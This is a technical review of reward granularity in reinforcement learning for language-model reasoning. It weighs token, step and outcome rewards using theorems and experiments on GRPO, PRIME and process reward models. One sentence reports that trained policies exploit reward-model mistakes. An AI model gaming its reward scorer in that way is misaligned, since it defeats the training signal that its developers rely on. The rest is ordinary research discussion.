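He and Li's case, in the first row, can still occur in sound steps. Suppose each of 20 tokens has a 1.4% chance of being a slip that ruins the answer. A step that avoids every slip raises the value from 0.60 to 0.80, or about 0.01 per token. A slip lowers it by at least 0.60 at a single token. Credit for careful work can therefore be spread across many tokens even when the blame for a mistake falls on one, so the penalty applies mainly to confirming that good tokens are good.

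### Pooling evidence across answers

The derivation also assumes that the trainer samples separately at each token. A learned scorer, such as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, instead in effect averages the outcomes of solutions that share similar passages.

Advocates of step scoring also pool evidence. The theoretical algorithm in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) samples one continuation from each of many states and fits a single Q-function to all the results. In He and Li's comparison, 500 steps with two continuations each gave a slightly better estimate of the average step advantage than 250 steps with four each. This finding applies to the average, not the score of any particular step, but it shows why covering more steps can be more useful than measuring fewer steps precisely.

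Pooling lets a scorer use outcome labels from across the training data, but to learn an effect of 0.01 it still needs thousands of labels from situations that it treats as alike. If these situations differ in ways that matter, it also learns a biased average. A scorer whose predictions are off by 0.05 can still estimate a difference of 0.01 correctly if it makes the same error before and after the token. Otherwise the error hides the effect, and more labels of the same kind won't help.

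### Credit that depends on the tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, but its splits don't follow units of meaning. For example, "indivisible" can be split in several ways, and "but" can be a different token when it has a capital letter or follows a space (He and Li). *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives an algorithm that breaks a text's usual tokens into smaller ones from the same vocabulary, choosing at random among the possible splits.

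If the tokenizer keeps "74" whole, that token has an advantage of −0.55. If it splits the digits, the "7" has an advantage of −0.55 and the "4" has zero. The step's advantage is −0.55 in both cases because it depends only on the values before and after the line. He and Li conclude that a step's score describes the reasoning, while token scores depend partly on how the tokenizer splits the text.

For training, though, dependence on the tokenizer is not clearly a fault. A policy gradient changes the probabilities of the policy's own tokens, so a model that has "74" as a single token needs one advantage for it, while a model that splits it into two tokens needs two. The dependence does cause trouble when scores pass between models with different tokenizers, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had their labelling model grade words.

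Step scores can also depend on tokenization. He and Li assume in their proof that both ways of splitting the text start and end in the same states. But a language model takes tokens as input, so the same text split differently is a different input and may have a different value. He and Li avoid this in practice by keeping the original tokens when they divide an answer into steps.

The same argument applies to steps. Merging two steps changes the number of steps and their scores but leaves the total for the answer unchanged. If token scores were ruled out because they depend on where the boundaries fall, step scores would be ruled out too, leaving only the outcome reward.

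### Thoughts as decisions

Samanta and colleagues formalize the argument about decisions as a Thought MDP, a Markov decision process in which each action is a whole thought instead of a single token. A thought is a run of tokens that ends with a stop pattern, and the state is the prompt plus the thoughts so far. They consider token-level actions "too fine" when the only reward is for the final answer.

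Their training method relies on resets, in which the policy returns to an earlier state and writes new continuations. Resets are most useful when they return to an "improvable" state, where some action has an advantage above a chosen threshold. If a fraction p of the states that the policy visits are improvable, their theorem shows that resetting only to those states reduces the number of samples by a factor of 1/p², which is 100 when one state in ten is improvable.

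In practice the model has to find an improvable state by itself. At the thought level, this is a state just before a recoverable error in reasoning. A model can look for such an error, which is probably easier than finding one faulty token among thousands. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model reads its failed answer, names the first faulty thought and resumes just before it. Samanta and colleagues checked where a model with 7 billion parameters chose to restart on coding problems. About half the restarts came no later than the failure that Claude Opus 4.5 had identified. At least one of four new attempts succeeded in 28.7% of these cases, compared with 16.3% when the model restarted after that failure.

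The theorem itself doesn't favour thoughts over tokens. The number of samples it requires grows with the square of the number of decisions and in proportion to the number of possible actions. Replacing single tokens with 20-token thoughts reduces the first factor 400-fold but, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, raises the number of possible actions from 10⁵ to 10¹⁰⁰. Thoughts are workable because a trained policy proposes only a few plausible ones, a restriction the theorem doesn't take into account.

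A single token can also be a choice that a model can revise. In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B factorises 1,092 and writes a second 7 where a 3 belongs. They restarted wrong answers either just before or just after the token where the value first dropped sharply. On a set of grade-school problems, the same model then succeeded 60% of the time from before the token and 23% from after it. They used fresh continuations, so noise in the first measurement doesn't explain the gap. The model only had to make another choice at that point, without recognising the token as a mistake. In another example, the sharp drops occur at tokens other than the visible arithmetic error, so a model looking for its mistake might not have restarted there.

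Larger actions are easier to justify for agents that use tools, because the environment responds only to a finished action. *CAPO: Critic-Guided Action-Aligned Policy Optimization for Advancing LLM Agent Capabilities* (2026), a different method from Xie and colleagues' CAPO, gives one advantage to each complete response, including its reasoning and tool call. But one wrong word, such as the nonexistent table name in Zhai and colleagues' database query, can still ruin a complete action.

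### Finding the boundaries of a step

Unlike tokens, steps often have no clear boundaries when reasoning is written as continuous prose, so He and Li tell the model to write headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2". This did not reduce the student's accuracy, which averaged 43.8% over eight benchmarks with the headings and 43.4% without. Qwen3-1.7B used the headings in 99.6% of 1,024 answers, but Gemma-4-E2B-it used them in only 75.4%.

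When the numbered headings are missing, He and Li look for repeated headings such as "Analysis" and "Conclusion". If they find no reliable boundary, they keep the remaining text as one step. An answer without any headings is therefore a single step, which makes step scoring the same as outcome scoring.

Samanta and colleagues also use the prompt to mark thoughts, and they say it is unclear how well their method would work on tasks that don't divide into clear steps. Prompting can produce steps for short, orderly solutions, but it is less certain to help with long reasoning in which a model changes its approach, returns to an old idea and checks several possibilities at once.

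### Noise against precision

These replies refute the claim that steps are always the better unit, but a narrower version of the argument about noise still holds. Separate token scores are more precise about location than step scores, but noisier. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a similar trade-off for agents, where finer credit becomes more attractive as the available actions differ more in expected outcome.

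Suppose a trainer samples 25 continuations per state and either scores each token separately or measures the step's advantage and divides it equally among the tokens. For the two examples, the table gives each method's expected squared error, summed over the tokens.

| Example | Separate token estimates | Step estimate, divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| Six tokens, one wrong digit with the whole effect of −0.55 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
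| Twenty tokens, each raising the value by 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.0008 |

Token estimates are more accurate for the wrong digit despite their noise, but they are about 400 times worse for the sound step, where they would reward or punish harmless tokens almost at random. P2T uses a full step score with a small adjustment for each token, which is a reasonable compromise when a trainer doesn't know in advance which kind of step an answer contains.

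## The case for rewarding only the final outcome

Advocates of outcome rewards think a trainer can do without token scores or step scores. Theorists have argued that outcome rewards already lead to the right update on average, and experimenters have found that the drawbacks of finer rewards can outweigh their benefits. Earlier evidence seemed to favor step scores. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) announced a record result in mathematics from a model rewarded for each correct step instead of only for the correct final answer.

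### The total is enough on average

PPO and GRPO usually assign zero reward to every token except the last. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls this the zero-reward assumption and finds it implausible, since people can grasp the main idea of a response well before its last word. But the paper proves that even if earlier tokens do earn rewards, an algorithm that receives only their total still follows the correct gradient on average.

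The proof relies on a property of baselines. The exact update multiplies ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) by the rewards from token t onwards. An algorithm that uses the total also includes the rewards of the earlier tokens. Those rewards, whose sum is c, were already fixed when the policy chose token t, so they multiply every candidate token equally, and their average contribution is

c Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = c ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = c ∇1 = 0.

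This extends Han and Hu's result, in which the only reward arrives at the end.

The theorem assumes that the score for the whole response equals the sum of its token rewards. A check of the final answer often doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a response reaches the right answer by luck, and a scorer gives −1 to an unsound step in it. With an outcome reward of 1, the total is 0. The trainer can safely replace the separate rewards with that 0, but a program that checks only the final answer would return 1. The theorem therefore justifies moving token scores to the end of the response, but not leaving them out. He and colleagues themselves recommend combining scores for the result, the steps and the format into one number.

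Their theory also suggests that methods such as PRIME and RTO improve on PPO by adding information rather than by identifying which tokens deserve credit. Xu and colleagues' experiment with edited answers fits this view, since most of the gain remained when each answer got a single reward.

However, a gradient that is right on average can still be very noisy. For example, if a 200-token answer has a 0.60 chance of success at the prompt, the squares of its exact token advantages add up to 0.24 on average, by Zhao and colleagues' result. If every token instead gets the outcome reward minus 0.60, the average square is 0.24 for each token and the total is 48, which is 200 times as large. Most of the excess is noise that has to average out over many answers, though no real scorer would remove all of it.

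He and colleagues recognise this problem. GRPO subtracts the same baseline at every token, although a promising partial answer needs a different baseline from a ruined one. They expect PPO and their own method, TRePO, to do better than GRPO if trainers can run them efficiently. TRePO estimates the value at selected tokens by sampling continuations from them, then interpolates between those tokens. Its advantages can differ from token to token, so He and colleagues are arguing against token-level reward models but not against token-level credit. They report no experiments with TRePO.

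### Step credit inside GRPO

GRPO may also reward steps within an answer, though its formula doesn't show this directly. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that whenever several answers in a group begin with the same tokens, GRPO in effect gives those tokens a step reward equal to the average outcome of the answers that share them.

Suppose three answers in a group of six are correct, so each correct answer gets a credit of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. Four answers open with "12 × 7 =". Three of these continue with "84", and two of those three reach the correct final answer. The fourth continues with "74" and gets the final answer wrong.

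| Tokens | Answers sharing them | Average outcome | Effective credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 7 = | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 84 | 3 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| 74 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 |

The four copies of "12" follow the same text, so they have the same gradient. Weighting these gradients by credits of +1, +1, −1 and −1 and adding them has the same effect as giving each copy the average credit, which is zero. The same argument applies down every branch, giving a tree of steps in which each step's reward is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value after it.

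The equality is exact if the loss averages over all tokens in a group at once, rather than within each answer first, and the trainer makes only one update per batch, so that PPO's clipping has no effect.

Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems to find out how often its answers share prefixes. All but 12 of the 6,700 groups of six answers contained a shared prefix, as did all 1,100 groups of 36. The proportion of tokens in shared prefixes rose sharply as accuracy levelled off.

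But a group counts even if the only overlap is a single opening token. Suppose the policy makes an even choice between two options at every tenth token and is certain of the rest. Two answers then agree on their first 100 tokens with a probability of 1 in 1,024. A group of 36 contains 630 pairs, so on average fewer than one pair agrees for that long, and a group of six almost never contains such a pair. Nearly all the tokens in a long answer would then get plain outcome credit. Answers also overlap more when a policy becomes less varied, so a policy that gets richer step credit may explore less.

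The theorem also adds no information to GRPO, because it describes the same update in different terms. It is a single-group version of the cancellation that makes equal credit work on average.

Sullivan and Koller use it to propose a change to GRPO, which counts a shared step once for every answer that contains the step. They think this makes the policy commit to common steps too quickly, or abandon a good answer because others with the same opening failed. Their λ-GRPO divides each token's term by the number of answers that share the token. But the repeated counting weights each branch by how often the policy takes it, as the gradient of the average reward requires, so λ-GRPO no longer follows that gradient.

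λ-GRPO may still train better policies than GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Qwen-based model averaged 55.8% after training with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO. When training included a penalty for diverging from the reference model, the averages were 57.4% and 53.9%. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 10.0% with λ-GRPO and 8.4% with GRPO without the penalty, and 9.7% and 10.0% with it. Each figure comes from one training run. GRPO without the penalty was also a weak baseline for the Qwen-based model, because it lowered the model's average from 51.8% before training.

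### How much outcome labels can teach

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare the amounts of data that outcome and process supervision need. They start from N recorded answers, each labelled only with its total reward R, and choose the reward function r̂ whose step rewards best add up to those totals:

minimise Σ over answers of [ Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ) − R ]².

A learner can then use r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards. Let J(π) be the true average reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its average under r̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

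|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) √[ C log(K/δ) / N ],

where H is the number of steps and K is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio between how often π takes an action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data does so.

Jia and colleagues show that learning from outcome labels requires data that cover individual states and actions, not whole answers as theorists had expected. Covering whole answers can take exponentially more samples. Outcome supervision therefore needs more samples than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in H, the number of steps in an answer. They suggest that any performance gap between outcome and process supervision in practice comes from the algorithms.

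The result requires that the true reward function be among the candidates and that the answers be independent samples from one policy. A polynomial factor can also be large. For a fixed error, the bound on N grows with H³, so moving from 10 steps to 200 tokens raises it by a factor of 8,000. (The data actually needed may be far fewer, since this is an upper bound.)

Coverage is a bigger problem for text. The state contains all the text so far, so the last state and action identify the whole answer. Covering every state and action then means covering every answer, and the exponential advantage disappears. If a trained policy is 10% more likely than the original to write each token of some 200-token answer, C is at least 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. Process supervision has the same problem with old data, so the comparison between outcome and process supervision still holds, but the guarantee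 becomes very weak. Collecting new answers from the current policy, as PRIME does, keeps the probability ratio close to 1.

The theorem is about labels, and the algorithm it supports trains on step rewards. The theorem therefore supports Yuan and colleagues' claim that outcome labels can produce a useful process reward at least as much as it supports training on outcomes alone. It does not solve the identification problem, because it bounds only a policy's average reward.

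Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, while Q-values can lead to a worse policy. Potential-based shaping explains the difference. A fixed policy's advantages add up to the outcome reward minus a constant for the prompt, so maximizing their sum also maximizes the outcome reward. Its Q-values don't add up this way, so a policy could collect more reward by staying longer in promising states.

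### Comparing rewards at equal cost

None of these theorems accounts for the resources needed to obtain a finer reward. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured them in 1,668 training runs on six models in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They gave each method the same budget, measured both in generated tokens and in GPU-hours of training, and wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study.

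Their main dense reward is a Monte Carlo reward. The trainer cuts each answer into six segments at five fixed positions and samples four continuations from each cut. A segment's reward is the change in estimated value from its start to its end, and every token in the segment receives it on top of the answer's GRPO advantage. The trainer scores the continuations and then discards them.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on hard MATH problems with numeric answers, and every token counted towards a budget of 12.25 million. Continuations took up 91% of the tokens generated with the Monte Carlo reward, so training with it made only 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO. The Monte Carlo reward led GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates, but trailed it by 14.3 points after the same number of tokens.

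Continuations take less time than their number suggests, because a GPU can generate many at once and the model isn't trained on them. With the same token budget, the Monte Carlo runs took 0.14 hours and the GRPO runs took 0.43. When Singh and colleagues stopped both after the same training time, the Monte Carlo runs still scored 7.8 points lower.

Using fewer continuations reduced the compute needed to calculate the reward without making the updates much noisier, since randomness in sampling the continuations accounted for only about 4% of the average squared size of the update. The table gives the difference from GRPO in percentage points over 12 new random seeds.

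| Continuations per cut | Updates within budget | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The size of the deficit depends partly on the length limit. This experiment limited answers to 380 tokens, which cut off 73% of the model's answers before training. In every run, the model learned in part to finish within the limit, and it learned less of this under a method with few updates. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points. Three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters had deficits of 8 to 10 points with the same 768-token limit.

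### Learned critics and reused samples

A learned critic doesn't need continuations. Singh and colleagues fitted a simple linear model that predicts the value of a partial answer from the policy's internal state, and refitted it on earlier answers before each update. When they rewarded each segment with the change in predicted value, accuracy at equal tokens was 0.4 points below GRPO's, which could be chance. When they used the prediction as a baseline, accuracy was 0.7 points above GRPO's, but only at the final evaluation. Fitting the critic increased training time by almost a quarter, and at equal training time the two versions were 1.2 and 0.7 points below GRPO.

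This critic scored partial answers poorly. Its squared error on the initial policy was 0.057, while the values had a variance of 0.076, so it explained only about a quarter of that variance. A more accurate critic might do better, though it might also take longer to train.

Another way to offset the extra computation is to learn more from each sample. In pilots with three seeds, reusing samples raised the Monte Carlo reward's accuracy by 7.7 points and lowered GRPO's by 5.9 at the same token budget. A larger study then allowed answers of up to 768 tokens and gave every method as much training time as GRPO needed to use up its token budget.

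| Method | Difference from GRPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo reward, four continuations | −3.3 |
| Monte Carlo reward, one continuation | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Value differences as advantages, four updates per batch | −1.1 |
| Training on the continuations as well | −5.2 |

Training on the continuations did worst because processing them made each update much slower. The two closest methods were only about a point behind, so this study is much weaker evidence against dense rewards than the 14.3-point deficit.

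Most of these methods also add the dense reward to GRPO's advantage, so even a perfect segment score couldn't remove the noise from the outcome reward. Only the third method in the table replaces the outcome advantage with value differences, and it also changes the number of updates per batch. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what accurate scores could achieve on their own.

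Still, the advantage after the same number of updates was small even before counting the extra computation. In a separate study with 14 seeds and a higher learning rate, Singh and colleagues found that adding the Monte Carlo reward with a low weight left accuracy within 3 points of GRPO's after the same number of updates. In a 43-run sweep on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the dense rewards beat GRPO's average gain. Choosing prompts the policy was predicted to solve about half the time improved accuracy by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another, using the same number of tokens. GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of those results.

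### The price of a log-ratio score

The experiments at equal compute covered models of up to 4 billion parameters, MATH and grade-school problems, and rewards for six segments. They didn't include a learned score for each token, and Singh and colleagues note that a separately trained implicit reward model might have a different balance of compute and benefit. Advocates of token scores can reply that PRIME needs no continuations, only one forward pass through the scorer, another through the reference model, and an update of the scorer.

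PRIME therefore adds nothing to a budget that counts only generated tokens, but it does add training time. In Singh and colleagues' main experiment, updating the policy took 61% of GRPO's time. If the scorer is as large as the policy, updating it takes about as long again, and each forward pass takes about a third of that, or 20% of GRPO's time. Together, the extra update and forward passes add roughly 100%, so PRIME would make about half as many updates as GRPO in the same time. From the running times above, an update with the four-continuation reward takes about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO update. With one continuation, it takes about 1.7 times as long, compared with about twice as long for PRIME, so a log-ratio reward might not be the faster option in this setting.

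The comparison should favour PRIME more when answers are long, because generating text then takes most of the training time. Continuations take longer, and the scorer's extra work is relatively small. Scoring tokens with a large separate model adds more work. One forward pass through Chen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter scorer takes about 23 times as much computation as one through their 3-billion-parameter policy.

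### Practice in large training runs

Outcome rewards are common in practice. Sullivan and Koller report that trainers have adopted GRPO for tool use, human preferences and especially mathematics, while learned PRMs have had limited use in reinforcement learning. They attribute the limited use of PRMs to the cost of step labels and to policies exploiting the scorers' mistakes. They knew of only four papers that combined GRPO with step rewards, including *DeepSeekMath*. Jia and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from 2025, as a success of learning directly from outcomes. This is weak evidence about how well token scores could work, because a developer may reasonably choose the simpler method even when a finer reward would help a little.

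Developers have already used one dense signal, on-policy distillation, to train released models. It needs neither continuations nor a new reward model. But a developer's strongest model has no stronger teacher to learn from, so the method is easiest to use for the smaller models in a family.

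## Do token scores mark the tokens that matter?

The tokens that matter are those with large positive or negative advantages, so a good token-level reward model should rank tokens roughly by advantage. This is hard to check because ordinary model-written reasoning has no token-level labels, and measuring small advantages by sampling takes thousands of continuations per token.

Researchers test token scores indirectly in several ways. They add up the scores in each step and check whether the totals identify an error that a human marked. They sample continuations to measure changes in the chance of success, then compare those changes with the scores. They compare the policy update that the scores produce with an estimate of the best update. They reword answers without changing the meaning and check whether the reward model still ranks them correctly. Most of these tests involve log-ratio scores,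 and most measure something coarser than a token, so a poor result doesn't necessarily count against token scoring in general.

### Locating the first wrong step

ProcessBench, the error-finding benchmark that Nikulkov used, contains mathematical solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Its F1 score combines a scorer's accuracy at finding that step in flawed solutions with its accuracy at reporting no error in sound ones. A scorer that never reports an error gets zero.

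Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, ran this test on token scorers built from four small and mid-sized models. They fine-tuned each model on worked solutions, sampled its answers to new problems, and trained the scorers on those answers with only the final result as a label. Yuan and colleagues had judged a step by adding up the log-ratios from the start of the answer to the end of that step, so high scores early in the answer can hide a later mistake. Adding up only the current step's tokens raised the average F1 of a log-ratio scorer built from Qwen3-0.6B from 23.8 to 25.4.

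The table gives the average F1 when each step is scored on its own tokens. EndoRM derives token rewards from the fine-tuned model without training it on correctness labels.

| Scorer | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| Log-ratio, DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| EndoRM | 30.6 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 28.8 |
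| Q-RM | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| Prefix-value learning | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |

All of these scores are low. The 7-billion-parameter step-level PRM in Nikulkov's comparison reached 73.5 on the same benchmark. That model was trained on step labels, while the scorers in the table were trained at most on final answers, so the gap reflects better labels as well as a different unit of scoring.

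On the two smallest models, EndoRM located errors better than either log-ratio scorer. At that size, training on outcome labels did not guarantee an improvement over scores computed directly from the starting model.

The same log-ratio scorers did reasonably well at choosing among whole answers. With Qwen3-8B, the cross-entropy scorer chose correct answers 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 47.3% for Q-RM and 46.8% for prefix-value learning. Ranking answers well is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can find the mistake within an answer.

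### Prefix-value learning

Gao and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. Training fits the sum of the log-ratios to the outcome label, but reinforcement learning and error-finding use the individual terms. Because of this same identification problem, the scorer may learn to divide the total according to the answer's layout instead of its logic.

The format of the training answers makes this plausible. The fine-tuned models mark their reasoning with tags such as ASSESS, ADVANCE and VERIFY, which ProcessBench solutions lack. A scorer that relies on such patterns can still rank answers that share the format but may fail on solutions that don't. However, Gao and colleagues didn't measure error-finding on answers in the training format, so their results can't separate the mismatch from the change of format.

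Their remedy, prefix-value learning, applies the outcome label after every token. The score of the first t tokens is the average log-ratio so far,

v̄ₜ = (β/t) Σ_{i ≤ t} log [ π_score(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_ref(aᵢ | sᵢ) ],

and the loss at that point is

Lₜ = −[ l log σ(v̄ₜ − m) + (1 − l) log(1 − σ(v̄ₜ + m)) ],

where l is the outcome label and m is a margin, 5 in the experiments. Training averages this loss over all the tokens. It pushes v̄ₜ above 5 in answers that end correctly and below −5 in answers that don't. This is close to Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, but here the prediction comes from a log-ratio instead of a separate output.

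As with that verifier, the label can mislead about a single passage but is informative over many answers. If training used no margin and unfiltered answers from the policy, the ideal σ(v̄ₜ) would be the value. With the margin, σ(v̄ₜ) no longer has that interpretation, but it separates good and bad openings more clearly. Removing the margin lowered the Qwen3-0.6B scorer's F1 from 39.1 to 37.0.

Prefix-value learning scored 13.7 points higher than the cross-entropy scorer on Qwen3-0.6B, but only 3.4 points higher on Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-0.6B, giving early tokens more weight in the loss raised F1 to 40.1, while giving late tokens more weight lowered it to 37.2. Late weighting did better at choosing among whole MATH answers, with 46.5% against 43.1% for early weighting. A scorer given most of an answer can often predict whether the result is correct without identifying where the reasoning failed.

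Q-RM complicates the diagnosis because it has the same mismatch, with training that constrains only an average over each whole answer, yet it came within a point of prefix-value learning on three of the four models. Both methods average over tokens, while the two log-ratio baselines use sums, so averaging may account for part of the improvement. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of labelling every prefix.

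Prefix-value learning also has a smaller mismatch. Training sets the average v̄ₜ, but a token's score is the change in the total, t × v̄ₜ, which is still that token's log-ratio. If the average drops from 2.0 after ten tokens to 1.9 after eleven, the predicted chance of success falls, but the total rises from 20 to 20.9, so the eleventh token gets a reward of +0.9. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the token score is not a change in probability.

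### Surface cues

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness to the log-ratio. A conventional reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the text, which can be similar for two sentences with the same meaning. A log-ratio instead depends on the probabilities of the particular tokens used.

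The analysis examines how raising the reward of one answer through training changes the reward of another. In a conventional model, the effect depends mainly on how similar the answers' internal representations are. In a log-ratio model, it depends more on which tokens the answers contain. Raising the reward of "the total is 84" could therefore leave the reward of "altogether that makes 84" unchanged or lower it.

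To test this, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same preference data and loss. The log-ratio models tended to rank answers less accurately than the conventional models on the original test set and after rewording or translation, but matched or beat them on mathematics and code. Relying on surface cues therefore hurts accuracy when the wording changes, but not necessarily when the model is tested on a new subject.

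The paper also challenges Chen and colleagues' argument that a model can't easily learn to score and write at once, by showing that good scoring doesn't require good writing. Razin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. The log-ratio scorer distinguished valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a conventional reward model, but it couldn't write a single valid route.

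A theorem in the same paper similarly shows that a log-ratio scorer can separate all correct answers from all wrong ones by a margin δ while multiplying the probability of a correct answer by at most exp(δ/β). This result is less reassuring because, with δ = 1 and β = 0.05, the value used in PRIME, the limit is a factor of about 485 million.

All these experiments scored whole answers, so they don't show which tokens received the reward. They do suggest why line breaks got larger rewards than the decisive numbers in Chen and colleagues' example. If correct answers tend to have a tidier layout, a line break can predict success without contributing to it. But one chosen example can't show how often this happens. The problem is also tied to a particular way of computing scores, and a token scorer with a conventional output layer could avoid some of it.

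### Comparing policy updates

Singh and colleagues tested whether rewards move the policy in a useful direction. GRPO's update is a weighted sum of the gradients of whole answers, so changing the weights can't make one token of an answer less likely without also affecting the rest of that answer. They therefore removed the part of each update that reweighting whole answers could have produced, and compared only what remained.

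For example, suppose the complete answer is "12 × 7 = 74", and the perfect token scores are −0.55 for the wrong "7" in "74" and zero for the other five tokens. Suppose also that the six tokens' gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another. A single weight on the whole answer can give every token the average score, −0.09. Token scoring adds the remainder, which is −0.46 on the wrong digit and +0.09 on each of the other five tokens.

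Singh and colleagues estimated a reference gradient from separately sampled continuations, then computed the cosine between its remainder and each reward's remainder. A cosine of 1 means the two remainders point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Reward | Cosine with the reference |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo reward for six segments | 0.84 |
| Log-ratio of the current policy to the reference model | −0.01 |
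| Monte Carlo reward shuffled within each answer | −0.01 |

For all three rewards, the remainder was between 0.86 and 0.95 times as long as the full update. The log-ratio therefore changed the update about as much as the Monte Carlo reward did, but the direction of its change was no more useful than that of shuffled credit.

This counts against using the ratio between a policy in training and its reference model to assign credit to tokens. The numerator in PRIME's ratio comes from a separately trained scorer, so this is not direct evidence against PRIME.

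The test also favours rewards that score segments, as the reference does. The cosine of 0.84 mainly shows that two independent sets of continuations give similar segment scores, and even so it ranged from 0.66 to 0.97 over four probes. Suppose an answer has six segments of 60 tokens each, and only one token affects success. A perfect token score credits that token alone, while the reference credits all 60 tokens in its segment. If the tokens' gradients again have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between the two remainders is only about 0.12. A perfect token scorer could therefore score poorly on this test, although averaging over many answers would make the two updates more similar. A high cosine doesn't guarantee a better policy either, as Singh and colleagues' training runs show.

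### The teacher's disagreement

He and Li used their measured step advantages to check whether the teacher-student log-ratio used in on-policy distillation identifies useful reasoning. The teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. For each step, they averaged the log-ratios of its tokens and converted the average back to a ratio. They then computed the correlation between these ratios and the step advantages.

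They compared the ratio with an answer probe, an alternative that takes little compute. After a step, the probe appends "Therefore, the answer is" and the correct answer, then records the average probability a model gives to the answer's tokens. The signal is how much this probability rises over the step. The probe requires the correct answer but no sampled continuations.

| Signal | Correlation in correct answers | Correlation in wrong answers |
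|---|---|---|
| Rise in the student's answer probe | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| Rise in the teacher's answer probe | 0.178 | 0.131 |
| Teacher's probability over student's | −0.092 | +0.109 |
| Teacher's probability alone | −0.104 | +0.089 |

In correct answers, the teacher slightly preferred the less useful steps. He and Li suggest that the teacher's disagreement with the student largely reflects the teacher's own preferences, not the student's chances of success. The student's probe did better, but its correlation of 0.246 with step advantages accounts for only about 6% of their variation.

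Noise in the measured advantages makes every correlation in the table look weaker than it is, so it doesn't explain why the teacher's ratio did worse than the probes.

Averaging over a step also hides differences between tokens. Suppose one token in a 20-token step has a log-ratio of −3.0, like the wrong digit in the earlier distillation example, and the others have zero. The average is −0.15, which converts to a ratio of 0.86. A sound step can get the same ratio if the teacher gives every token a slightly lower probability than the student does. The weak correlation is therefore evidence against using the average to score a step, but a very low ratio at one token might still mark an error.

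Finding a weak step also doesn't necessarily show where a correction would help. In wrong answers, replacing a step with the teacher's version raised the student's chance of success by 0.064 on average. No signal computed from the student's own step had a correlation above 0.08 with the benefit of replacing that step.

### One token at a time

The poor results so far come from particular kinds of scorers, such as those that learn from total scores for whole answers or measure agreement with a teacher model. To reject token scoring in general, we would need evidence that even a well-made scorer cannot pick out the important tokens.

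Gao and colleagues came closest to testing single tokens. They cut answers to MATH-500 problems at random points, took the five most likely next tokens at each cut, and had the Qwen3-0.6B policy finish the answer once from each. Across 2,500 such branches, the token scores from prefix-value learning had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. The running total was more informative, with an AUC of 0.64. AUC measures how well a score separates successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

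The result looks damning, but even perfect token scores would have a low correlation on such a test. By Zhao and colleagues' result, the squared advantages in an answer of T tokens add up on average to V(1 − V), where V is the chance of success at the prompt. This is also the variance of the outcome. For answers of equal length to one prompt, the correlation between a sampled token's exact advantage and the outcome is therefore

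√[ V(1 − V)/T ] / √[ V(1 − V) ] = 1/√T,

which is 0.07 for 200 tokens. The limit is probably higher in Gao and colleagues' test, because it includes unlikely tokens, which can have larger effects. But with 2,500 branches the correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so the test can't reliably distinguish a useless scorer from a mediocre one. Finishing each branch many times would give a much sharper test.

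It also matters how many tokens have an effect worth finding. On 1,000 training prompts, Gao and colleagues found that the policy gave a probability of at least 0.10 to an average of only 1.33 next tokens per position, and these held 96% of the total probability. So at roughly two-thirds of positions or more, the policy had only one likely token. Near-certain tokens can hardly change the value, so large effects must come mostly from positions with more than one likely token and from rare mistakes. The mistakes may be among the unlikely tokens that hold the remaining 4% of the probability, or about eight tokens in a 200-token answer.

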